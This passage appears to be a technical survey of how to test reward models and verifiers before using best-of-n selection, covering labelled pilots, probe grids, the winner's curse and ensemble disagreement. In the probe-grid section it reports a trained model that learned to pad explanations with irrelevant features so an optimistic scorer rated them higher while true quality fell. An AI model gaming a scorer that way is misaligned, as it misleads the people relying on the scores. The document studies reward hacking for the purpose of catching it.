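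A fixed rule failed on the software-repair tasks, where an LLM verifier estimated the probability that each proposed repair was correct. With one attempt per task, rejecting repairs below a probability of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT turned the verifier off when there was only one attempt, used a lenient threshold for two attempts, and used a stricter one for four or more.

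Choosing a plan is easier than predicting its success rate. In one test on MATH, the largest error in the predicted success rates averaged 11.1 points, yet the chosen plan was only 0.54 points worse than the best. Most of the error came from differences between the calibration tasks and the test tasks, which shifted the predictions for all plans in the same direction and did not change their order. Iyengar also proves a bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best, but with 70 calibration tasks, 70 test tasks and 13 plans the bound is 60 points, so the evidence for the method comes from the measured results.

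The forecasts had a mixed record. Iyengar compared them with a simpler method that fits a power law to the pilot's success rates and extends the curve to larger budgets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for budgets larger than the pilot's.

| What the pilot had to predict | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, simulated accept-or-reject verifier | 1.9 | 7.6 |
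| Software repair, LLM verifier with a threshold | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| CodeContests, public tests as the verifier | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests as the verifier | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Coverage in mathematics and code, no verifier | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Software repair, highest verifier score | 3.3 | 1.6 |

SPLIT does best where success levels off at a ceiling, which the power law does not predict. Only the last row tests ordinary best-of-n selection, and there the simpler method had half the error. When the system returns the highest-scoring answer, the ceiling is the accuracy of answers at the very top of the score range, rather than the average accuracy of the accepted answers. A pilot has few examples in that range, and Iyengar found that the forecast was sensitive to assumptions about them. Replacing the observed tail of the scores with that of a normal distribution turned an overestimate of 5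 points into an underestimate of 7.

### Labelling the top of the ranking

A pilot for best-of-n can avoid such assumptions by measuring the top of the ranking directly. If each prompt has K labelled candidates, they give the exact average result of best-of-n on random subsets of the pool, for every n up to K. Rank the candidates from the lowest score to the highest, and let c_j be the true quality of the candidate at rank j. Best-of-n returns this candidate if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 candidates below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

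V(n) = sum over j = n, …, K of c_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

The reversing scorer in the first section ranks four answers whose qualities, from lowest score to highest, are 0.68, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.70. The formula gives expected qualities of 0.743, 0.765, 0.750 and 0.700 for one, two, three and four samples. A single labelled pool of four answers is therefore enough to show that two samples are better than four for this prompt and scorer.

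Gui and colleagues turned this calculation into an audit that checks its own recommendation. They used public pools of 32 answers per prompt and proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into two halves with the same mix of generators.
2. On the first half, subtract the average quality of all 32 answers from the average quality of the four with the highest scores. This is the tail excess.
3. If the tail excess is positive or zero, keep the budget at 32. If it is negative, choose the budget from 1 to 32 that has the highest V(n) on the first half.
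4. Compare the chosen budget with 32 on the second half.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

Testing on the second half matters because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. A budget that looks best on some prompts will usually do worse on new ones, so a team that chose and tested it on the same prompts would overestimate the benefit.

The audit's tail excess predicted well where a lower budget would help, but rank accuracy did nearly as well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, tail excess scored 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, a difference well within sampling error. Averaging the top two or top eight answers instead of the top four also gave similar results. The evidence therefore supports labelling one's own pool more strongly than using any particular statistic computed from the labels.

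Chen and colleagues also favor averaging over several top answers, because ordinary best-of-n at n = K depends on a single answer per prompt. Their best-of-n curves changed considerably when they returned the second-highest-scoring answer instead of the highest. Their reliability metric is the ratio of top-fraction quality to average quality. To estimate it from a pool of 256 answers, they repeatedly draw random subsets of about 120 to 200, compute the ratio for each, and average the results.

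Averaging makes the measurement steadier but can hide a flaw that affects only part of the chosen fraction. For the hypothetical scorer whose top 1% of answers are worthless, the top 10% still have an average quality of 0.85, about 1.7 times the overall average. The scorer looks good by this measure, but the expected quality of the answer it selects in best-of-256 is 0.08.

### Budgets larger than the pool

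The formula for V(n) only applies up to n = K. Drawing from the pool with replacement would produce values for larger budgets, but these would only reflect the top answer in each pool being selected increasingly often. The pool doesn't contain the higher-scoring answers the model would have written if it had kept sampling.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong in a way that gets it an extremely high score. With 32 answers per prompt, about 3% of the pools contain such an answer. In a pilot with 200 prompts, these answers would spoil about six picks, which is hard to notice among the other wrong picks. With 1,000 answers per prompt, they would spoil 63% of the picks. Gui and colleagues' proof about finite pools implies that a curve still rising at 32 answers does not justify using 256.

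Adding prompts does not fully solve this problem. It produces more examples of the rare answer, which someone reading the labels carefully might spot, but V(32) still measures selection from only 32 answers. A team that plans to draw 256 samples needs at least some prompts with 256 candidates each.

### Testing errors on purpose

Another way to find rare errors is to write examples of them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a set of texts with known flaws, which they call a probe grid, and scored it before any training.

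Their tasks involve programs that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's authorization level. A language model must explain each decision by citing the features responsible. The ten features have 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered in each case and give every explanation a true score. For 60 cases, they generated explanations that were faithful, incomplete or padded with irrelevant features, and others that stated the wrong decision or cited only irrelevant features.

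They measured two properties of each scorer on this grid. The selection error is the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half, so it equals one minus the rank accuracy. The signed gap is the average of the scorer's score minus the true score. A scorer with a positive gap is called optimistic.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against each scorer. The model's explanations had an average true score of 0.73 before training.

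| What the scorer checks | Selection error on the grid | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | 0% | 0.87 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 50% | 0.71 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 21% | 0.67 |
| Whether the explanation cites all the relevant features | 13% | 0.69 |

The last two scorers give scores that are too high because they do not penalize irrelevant features. During training, the model learned to cite more of these features. In one case it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The scorer in the third row gave the final explanations an average of 0.94, although their true score had fallen. The scorer in the second row had the highest selection error but did less damage, because it gave nearly every explanation full marks and the model could learn little from it.

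In best-of-n selection, the same scorer would produce ties, so the picks would be random, while the optimistic scorers would favor padded answers whenever the model wrote them. This is an inference, because Arunkumar and colleagues tested training, not selection. They also found that the size of the damage did not replicate. Training against the scorer in the third row did harm in all ten replication runs, but the harm was statistically clear in only seven.

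A probe grid can include an error that the model makes once in 10,000 attempts, but only if somebody thinks of it, and it doesn't show how often the error occurs. A pool of sampled answers includes errors that nobody anticipated, at their natural frequency, but is likely to miss rare ones. A team choosing a reward model for mathematics could therefore supplement its sampled answers with a few dozen wrong solutions written in a confident style, or solutions that give the right final number after an invalid argument.

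### Predicting gains without scoring every model

A pilot takes a lot of work when a team is choosing among dozens of language models and wants to know which would benefit most from best-of-n. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2027) tried to predict the gain from the sampled answers alone, so that the reward model would need to score only the most promising cases.

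They tested 56 configurations, each a combination of a small language model, a post-training method and a task domain, either mathematics or programming. For each one, they drew 64 answers to each of 200 labelled prompts at three sampling temperatures. They then fitted a linear regression to four statistics:

- how much the share of the most common answer varies between prompts
- the median entropy of the answers to a prompt, which is high when the samples are spread over many different answers
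- how much the length of the answers to a prompt varies
- how early the first correct answer appears, which is the only one of the four that needs labels

They tested the regression by repeatedly leaving out all configurations that shared a language model and a domain, fitting it to the rest, and predicting the gains of those left out. The predicted and measured gains had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The accuracy of a single answer alone predicted the gains poorly, with a correlation of −0.24.

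However, the labels on a new configuration may contribute very little to this result. On the 50 configurations with complete data, the four statistics had a correlation of 0.890 with the gains, compared with 0.889 for the mean entropy of the answers, which needs no labels. Zhang and Li still needed labels to measure the gains to which they fitted the regression. The regression also doesn't use the reward model's scores for the new configuration, so it cannot detect when the reward model is unusually bad at judging that configuration's answers. It predicts the gain from selecting with a scorer that works about as well as it did before. This probably explains why predictions fitted to one reward model's gains also ranked the gains of another, with a correlation of 0.85.

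The predictions can fail in a new domain. In an earlier analysis with 18 statistics, Zhang and Li left out all the programming configurations and predicted their gains from the others. The correlation was −0.56, so configurations with higher predicted gains tended to have lower actual gains. One likely reason is that they counted two programs as the same answer if the function names and arguments matched, even if the programs behaved differently. The four-statistic version transferred well from GSM8K to MATH-500, with a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation was only 0.35 on new samples from HumanEval, even though the same programming problems were in the data used to fit it.

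The method also saves only a modest amount of GPU time. Scoring one configuration took about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and fitting the regression required about 19 scored configurations, so the method saves time overall only after it has replaced the scoring of another 19. It suits an organization that compares many models, but it can't replace a check of the scorer the organization finally deploys.

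### One pilot from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to answer 10,000 short-answer questions with best-of-32. It draws 200 at random, samples 32 answers to each from the model it plans to use, scores all 6,400 answers, and has an expert work out the correct answer to each question. The table shows invented but realistic results, computed with the formula for V(n).

| Sample budget n | Accuracy of the pick | Coverage |
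|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 51% |
| 8 | 45% | 61% |
| 16 | 44% | 70% |
| 32 | 40% | 77% |

The scorer ranks the right answer above the wrong one in about 80% of pairs, and selecting with it is better than picking at random at every budget. But accuracy seems to peak at 8 samples and then fall by 5 points, while recovery drops from about half to a quarter.

To check whether the fall could be due to chance, the team subtracts each question's expected accuracy with 32 samples from its expected accuracy with 8. If these 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 0.3/√200, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is then 0.8 to 9.2 points. This interval excludes zero, but it overstates the evidence for a fall because the team chose 8 as the highest point on the same curve.

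The team therefore splits the questions in half. On the first 100, the best number of samples is again 8. On the other 100, accuracy is 4 points higher with 8 samples than with 32, with an interval from −2 to 10. This does not prove that accuracy falls, but the team still chooses 8 because best-of-32 needs four times as many samples, is unlikely to be more than about 2 points better, and may well be worse. Before using best-of-8, the team should also measure the accuracy of majority voting on the same answers, since it might be higher and measuring it requires no more labels.

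The rule that Gui and colleagues tested would have kept the budget at 32. In this example, the four highest-scoring answers to each question are right 46% of the time on average, 18 points more than all answers, so the tail excess is clearly positive. It turns negative only when top-ranked answers are worse than average. The rule can therefore detect a scorer that does serious harm, but not one that would do better with a smaller budget. With 200 labelled questions, the team can find the peak from the curve itself, provided that it tests the chosen budget on questions it did not use to choose it.

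The size of the pilot determines how small a difference it can detect. With the same standard deviation of 0.3, the margins of error are as follows:

| Labelled prompts | 95% margin for the difference between two budgets |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±4 points |
| 800 | ±2 points |
| 3,200 | ±1 point |

Fifty prompts are enough to detect a scorer that ruins a large share of the answers, but far too few to tell whether 8 or 16 samples per prompt works better. Sampling more candidates for the same prompts lets the pilot test larger sample counts, but it does little to reduce the uncertainty, most of which comes from which prompts are in the pilot.

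Even a successful pilot can miss problems. It doesn't test budgets above 32. If a tenth of the questions are about geometry, the pilot includes only about 20 of them, with a margin of 13 points, so best-of-8 could be harmful there without anyone noticing. If none of the 200 picks contains a particular dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 such errors in the full set.

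### Label costs and changing conditions

One objection is that labelling takes a lot of work, which is why the team needed a learned scorer. The amount of work depends mainly on whether answers can be matched automatically. In the example, one expert answer per question was enough to label all 32 samples. For essays or advice, someone would have to judge each sample separately, which would mean 6,400 judgments.

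A team can reduce the number of judgments by labelling only some of the answers in each pool, because the formula for V(n) gives most weight to the top-ranked ones. For best-of-8 in a pool of 32, the eight highest-scoring answers carry 93% of the weight. Labelling these and two random ones from the rest would take 2,000 judgments instead of 6,400, with only a little more uncertainty. A team that has labelled whole pools can reuse the labels to test any number of new scorers on them, because the labels don't depend on the scorer.

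Another language model can supply the labels. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 256 answers to each of 100 prompts for $199, or less than a cent per answer, and estimated that a cheaper model would have done it for $10. But checking a reward model against these labels only measures its agreement with the labelling model, so a reward model that makes the same mistakes will pass. If people also labelled a random sample of the answers, their labels would at least show how far to trust the language model's other labels.

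A more serious objection is that a pilot can go out of date when the generator changes, because the same scorer can judge one model's answers well and another's badly. Gui and colleagues found that Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model, had a tail excess of +13 percentage points on programs written by Llama-3-8B and −13 points on programs written by Claude 3 Haiku for the same set of tasks. Someone who ran a pilot with Llama-3-8B would have concluded that they should draw more samples, and with Claude 3 Haiku that they should not.

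Better generators can also make more convincing mistakes. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. The stronger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. Such a uniform shift doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares answers from the same generator, but it does affect any system that accepts answers above a fixed score.

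The usual reply is to repeat the pilot whenever the generator, the scorer or the type of question changes. A team with an answer key needs only compute to do this, because the key still applies to the new model's answers. Other teams have to pay for new labels, which could be impractical if models are updated often. Labelling 20 picks a week would reveal a collapse in accuracy fairly quickly, but detecting a loss of a few points would take months. Gradual changes in the questions are harder to deal with, because there is no clear point at which to repeat the pilot.

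## Whether the spread of scores measures a scorer's noise

Repeating a pilot usually takes new labels, while the spread of the scores is available for every prompt without them. A team could use the spread to monitor noise only if noisy scorers produced scattered scores and accurate ones did not. But in best-of-n the scores belong to n different answers, and a good scorer should give different scores to answers of different quality. Ten different readings from a bathroom scale show that it is unreliable because they all measure the same person.

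### Quality and error in one variance

For the answers to one prompt, write the score as

S = a · Q + E

where Q is true quality, a is the number of points by which the score rises for each point of quality, and E is an error uncorrelated with Q. The variances then add up:

Var(S) = a² · Var(Q) + Var(E)

The n scores give an estimate of the left side, but not of how it divides between the two terms on the right.

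Suppose two scorers rate the same answers, whose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Both scorers produce normally distributed scores with a variance of 1, but quality accounts for 90% of the variance in one scorer's scores and only 10% in the other's. A scorer's correlation with quality is the square root of this share.

| | 90% quality, 10% error | 10% quality, 90% error |
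|---|---|---|
| Score spread (standard deviation) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average top score of 16, above the mean | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Rank accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Best-of-16 gain, in standard deviations of quality | 1.68 | 0.56 |

The two scorers produce identical histograms of scores, no matter how many answers they rate. The average gap between the top two scores is also the same, as is the typical value of any other statistic computed from the scores. Yet selecting with one scorer gains three times as much as selecting with the other.

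The spread also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. The next table includes prompts whose answers differ widely in quality and prompts whose answers are similar. The last scorer in the table is blunt, meaning that its scores hardly respond to quality.

| Score spread | Quality spread | a | Error spread | Correlation | Best-of-16 gain, in points of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
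| 1.0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

Scores can spread widely because the scorer detects large differences in quality or because it makes large errors, and they can fall close together because the candidates are similar or the scorer is blunt. The blunt scorer in the last row has a fifth of the spread of the noisy scorer in the second row, but selecting with it gains over four times as much.

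Comparing prompts under a single scorer doesn't solve the problem. If the scorer's errors are equally large on every prompt, a wider spread means the answers differ more in quality, so selection is more useful. If answer quality varies equally on every prompt, a wider spread means larger errors, so selection is less useful. A rule based on the spread could therefore be right for one task and backwards for another.

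### Tail spread as a warning sign

Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the highest scores predicts when a large budget does harm. In their study of public answer pools, choosing a smaller budget reliably improved accuracy on held-out prompts in only 9 of 130 cases. The labelled tail excess predicted these harmful cases with an AUC of 0.983, as mentioned earlier. AUC is the chance that a random harmful case ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The score-only spread had an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

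An AUC below one half means that the harmful cases tended to have narrower spreads. This could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval of 0.133 to 0.589 includes one half. Reversing the rule would give an AUC of 0.645, but a team would need labels to know to reverse it. The labelled measure's advantage is much clearer, at 0.628 with an interval of 0.384 to 0.858. Gui and colleagues give no formula for the spread. Unless they standardized the scores first, the spread also reflects differences in scale among the 13 reward models, which are unrelated to quality.

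They explain the failure with a version of Bayes' rule. Let μ be the share of right answers, and let p₁ and p₀ be the score densities of right and wrong answers. Then

odds that an answer with score s is right = μ/(1 − μ) · p₁(s)/p₀(s)

The observed scores give only the combined density, μ · p₁(s) + (1 − μ) · p₀(s), where μ is the share of answers that are right, and p₁ and p₀ are the score densities for right and wrong answers. Suppose half of all answers are right and the combined density at some high score is 0.02. If p₁ is 0.036 and p₀ is 0.004 at that score, an answer with this score is right 90% of the time. If the two values are swapped, it is right 10% of the time. The combined density is 0.02 in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of the tail of the scores would not show whether to trust the top answer.

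The shape of the tail becomes informative about the scorer's errors once labels separate wrong answers from right ones. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting, against s, the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s. If the errors are independent of quality, a curve that steepens suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests Laplace errors, and a curve that flattens suggests heavy-tailed errors. The same plot for all answers together could flatten because a few right answers score extremely well.

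### How far the top score overstates quality

The variance decomposition also gives the size of the winner's curse, the tendency of the top score to be too high. Suppose that a point of score is worth a point of quality, so a = 1, and that quality and error are normal and independent. Let μ now be the average quality of the answers to the prompt, σ the score spread, and h the share of the score variance that comes from quality. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

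E[Q | S = s] = μ + h · (s − μ)

For example, if h is one half, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Best-of-n chooses by the scores alone, so the formula also holds for the selected answer. Its score is on average σ · m(n) above the mean, where m(n) is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This gives

expected lead in quality = h · σ · m(n)

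expected overstatement = (1 − h) · σ · m(n)

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives a more general version and relates it to the "optimizer's curse" that Smith and Winkler described in 2006. This version includes an error shared by all candidates, which cancels when best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. The table shows the overstatement for a score spread of 1.

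| Sample budget n | Average lead of the top score | Overstatement if 10% of the variance is error | Overstatement if 90% is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 2.11 |

The lead in the second column is observable, but choosing between the last two columns requires h, which cannot be determined from the scores. Correcting every candidate's score with the same h would not change the best-of-n pick, but it could change whether to accept it. A team that wants answers at least one point better than average should accept the typical best-of-16 pick if error makes up 10% of the variance and reject it if error makes up 90%.

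### Four kinds of spread

Papers on scorers use words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" for measurements of several different things, only one of which is the spread of scores across candidates.

| Spread | What varies | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across candidates | The answer | Quality differences and error combined | How much is error |
| Across repeated scorings | Random choices during scoring | The part of the error that changes each time | Errors that recur every time |
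| Across ensemble members | The reward model | Errors that differ between the models | Errors that the models share |
| Inside a predicted distribution | The rating that the model predicts | Disagreement among the people who rated the training data | Errors in the prediction itself |

### Scoring the same answer again

Scoring the same answer again is the closest equivalent to repeating a physical measurement. We can write the k-th score of an answer as Q + B + ε_k, where Q is the answer's quality, B is an error that recurs in every scoring, and ε_k is an error that changes each time. The variance across repeated scores estimates Var(ε). Averaging K scores divides this variance by K but leaves B unchanged.

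The next table assumes that quality and both errors each have variance 1. Repeat reliability is the share of the variance that would recur if the scorer rated the same answers again.

| Scorings averaged | Repeat reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.67 |
| 16 | 97% | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.71 |

The averaged score becomes perfectly repeatable, but half of its variance is still error. An ordinary reward model is deterministic. It gives an answer the same score every time, even without averaging, so its repeat variance is zero however wrong the score is.

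Averaging repeated scores can help when an LLM judge's scoring is partly random. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, where an AI agent works in a computer's command line. They averaged all possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, rather than taking the most likely grade. This score favored the successful attempt in 74.7% of pairs with a single scoring and in 77.5% when they averaged 16 scorings.

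By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the variance in the score difference between the successful and the failed attempt came from randomness in the scoring. If that difference is normally distributed across pairs, accuracies of 74.7% with single scores and 77.5% with averages of 16 imply average differences of 0.67 and 0.76 standard deviations, which means that averaging removed about 22% of the variance. If all the variance had been random, averaging 16 scores would have raised the accuracy to over 99%. The remaining three quarters include recurring errors and real differences in how clearly one attempt was better. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to biases that the repeats share, especially on hard examples.

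They also scored one pair of attempts 100 times. Both tried to speed up a database query, but only one had checked the result properly.

| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability-weighted grade, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Probability-weighted grade, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Even repeat variance can be misleading when the scale is coarse. The verdict changed least often with the most likely grade, because that method gave a tie 88 times, but breaking those ties at random would give the right verdict only 56% of the time. The weighted grades vary more but are more accurate.

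Selecting among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised success on the benchmark from 83.1% to 86.5% when the scorer used probability-weighted grades, eight repeats and three separate criteria. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so this method achieved 38% of the possible gain. The improvement is useful, but only part of it came from the repeats.

Essay grading shows more directly that a repeatable score need not be accurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade student essays, usually three times each. One or two gradings were enough for a repeat reliability of at least 0.80. Yet the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, partly because human scores contain errors too. Even with repeats averaged, the judges were less accurate than a second trained human on most of the essay sets.

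Judges that correlated equally well with human scores disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Much of this disagreement came from differences in strictness. If a judge is equally strict with every answer, its strictness affects which answers pass a fixed threshold but not which one best-of-n selects. Repeated grading by the same judge cannot reveal this strictness.

Rewording the grading instructions can reveal other errors that repeating the same wording would miss. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the instructions, the order of the judges from strict to lenient hardly changed in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

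### Reliability figures that include lasting errors

Some studies interpret all the variation that repeated scoring does not explain as real differences in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times. It attributes the 55.3% of the variance that lay between questions to real differences in quality and the other 44.7% to noise. But if a judge scores the answer to one question too high every time, that error adds to the variance between questions, so the 55.3% includes recurring errors as well as differences in quality.

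*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise interprets a reliability of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% measurement error. It estimates a hidden quality for each rated sample from the judge's scores under different versions of the prompt. Varying the prompt improves on repeating the same one, but the method still counts an error as quality if it persists under every version.

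Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a ratio also depends on how varied the rated answers are. Suppose a judge's error has a variance of 0.3. On a benchmark where answer quality has a variance of 0.7, the judge's reliability is 70%. On several samples from one model, where quality has a variance of only 0.1, its reliability is 25%, although its errors are the same size. A reliability measured on varied answers can therefore be far too high for best-of-n, where the candidates tend to be similar.

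### Disagreement within an ensemble

Training several reward models reveals some errors even if each model is deterministic. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. A larger reward model labelled the training pairs and also supplied the "true" quality scores in the tests.

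They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The multiple that worked best was one half. The following invented scores show what these rules can and cannot correct.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
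| Wrong, overrated by one model | 6.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, overrated by all five | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean selects the wrong one and the other two rules select the right one. If the third is also available, all three rules wrongly select it. Its variance is as small as the right answer's because all the models make nearly the same error.

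Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. For their main reward models, which had 44 million parameters, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over the average single model. When they flipped 25% of the training labels at random, the improvement was about 75%. Selection by the mean still led to overoptimization with the flipped labels, but the two cautious rules did not.

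These results show that differences between seeds capture a harmful part of the error. But the labels in this experiment matched the "true" quality except for random flips, so the training data contained no systematic bias for all five models to learn. If human annotators consistently preferred longer answers, for instance, five models trained on their choices would probably all learn to score longer answers higher. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

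Ensemble variance is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the error. If the models score on the same scale, high variance means that at least some of them are wrong about an answer. Low variance can mean either that the models are accurate or that they share a mistake. Models trained on different data or with different methods may share fewer mistakes. The next section considers what we can infer from their agreement.

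### Predicted score distributions

A reward model can also output a distribution of scores for one answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built such a model by attaching a small diffusion network to a frozen language model. The language model encodes the prompt and answer, and the diffusion network turns random noise into a score in ten steps. Repeating these steps with new noise produces a sample of scores, which can form separate clusters if people judge the answer differently.

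They compared the predicted distributions with repeated human ratings from 0 to 4. The model's predictions of helpfulness were closer to these ratings than were a single predicted rating or one fixed distribution for every answer. Its predictions also formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed, doing so for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings, compared with 37.6% of those whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point.

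The spread of such a distribution is thus partly a prediction of human disagreement. That prediction is useful, but it doesn't measure the error of the average score. People may disagree about an answer whose average rating the model predicts perfectly, or all dislike an answer that the model rates highly with little spread. On a factual question, disagreement among raters may also have little to do with which answer is correct.

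Averaging more scores from the diffusion network improves its accuracy. One version of the model rose from 56.5% on RewardBench 2 with a single score per answer to 65.6% with the average of 32. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage over deterministic reward models, which cannot improve in this way. But much of the improvement comes from removing randomness that the sampling introduced. ArmoRM, a deterministic model trained on the same data, got 66.5% there. The diffusion model still did better on average over all the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used, with 66.2% against 62.3%.

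They then tested whether the distribution helps identify unreliable picks. For each prompt, they estimated the chance that the second-ranked answer deserved a higher score than the first, and they rejected the 30% of picks with the highest chance. On five tasks with known correct answers, accuracy on the remaining prompts rose by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in mathematics, from 50.8% to 57.0%, while a perfect signal would have reached 72.5% at the same rejection rate.

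This estimated chance depends on the gap between the two average scores as well as on the spread of each distribution. The effect of the spread is clearer in another of their tests, which ranked candidates by the average score minus 0.4 standard deviations instead of by the average alone. With 32 candidates, this raised accuracy from 57.64% to 57.80%. Accuracy improved at every sample budget they tried, but never by more than 0.18 points on these tasks. On another benchmark with two or three candidates per prompt, it improved by 0.24 to 0.38 points. The predicted spread carried some information about which answer to choose, but very little compared with the average score.

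### When the spread does become informative

The spread of scores across candidates can reveal the noise if something else is known about quality or error. The simplest assumption is that the error variance is the same for every prompt. A team can then estimate it once from a labelled pilot and subtract it from each new prompt's score variance to get the variance due to quality. Suppose one point of score corresponds to one point of quality and the error variance is 0.25. A prompt with a score variance of 0.30 has an expected best-of-16 gain of 0.16 points, while one with a variance of 1.25 has an expected gain of 1.58 points. The team could use these estimates to decide which prompts should get more samples.

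The estimates are rough when n is small. With 16 normally distributed scores, the standard error of the variance is about 37% of its value. For a true variance of 0.30, that is 0.11, about twice the 0.05 that comes from quality. The assumption is most plausible for new prompts of the same kind as those in the pilot, with the same generator and scorer. It fails if the scorer makes larger errors on bad answers, which is also when best-of-n can do the most harm.

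The noise is also measurable when a score is an average over many independent tests. In the self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions at a time. The loop scores each version by the share of test questions the model answers correctly with it, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The score is noisy because it depends on which questions are in the test set, and the size of this noise can be estimated from the results on individual questions.

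For example, suppose the results on individual questions imply that each question contributes a variance of 0.08 to the comparison between versions. With 16 questions, the noise in a version's score has a variance of 0.08/16, or 0.005. If the versions' scores have a variance of 0.008, the remaining 0.003 comes from real differences between versions. Real differences therefore account for 37.5% of the variance, so a version that scores 8 percentage points above average is probably only about 3 points better than average.

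Hu and Tang tested the same kind of correction on held-out questions. With 16 test questions, the real lead of the best version over the average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Corrections computed from a loop's own results reduced the error in the average estimated lead, relative to the held-out value, from 5.0 percentage points to no more than 0.6. The estimate from any single loop was much less precise. The method should also suit programs scored on randomly chosen tests, but it can measure only the noise from choosing the tests, and it doesn't detect scoring errors caused by wrong expected results.

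It is tempting to apply this calculation to an LLM judge that checks an answer against a list of requirements, since its score is also a sum of parts. A standard coefficient from educational testing, KR-20, estimates reliability from how strongly the verdicts on different requirements go together. For K requirements with an average correlation of ρ, it is approximately

K · ρ / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

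Zhu tested KR-20 on answers with ten requirements each, built so that the correct verdicts were known in advance. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the verdicts of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. Both values are low because an answer that meets one requirement often misses another. Treating KR-20 as the judge's reliability would therefore wrongly attribute about half of the variance to the judge's error.

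In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% had an average KR-20 between 0.01 and 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed. Errors can also raise KR-20. Independent errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered it to 0.470 on average, but the judge's real errors tended to cluster in the same answers, so the calculation counted some of them as true differences between answers.

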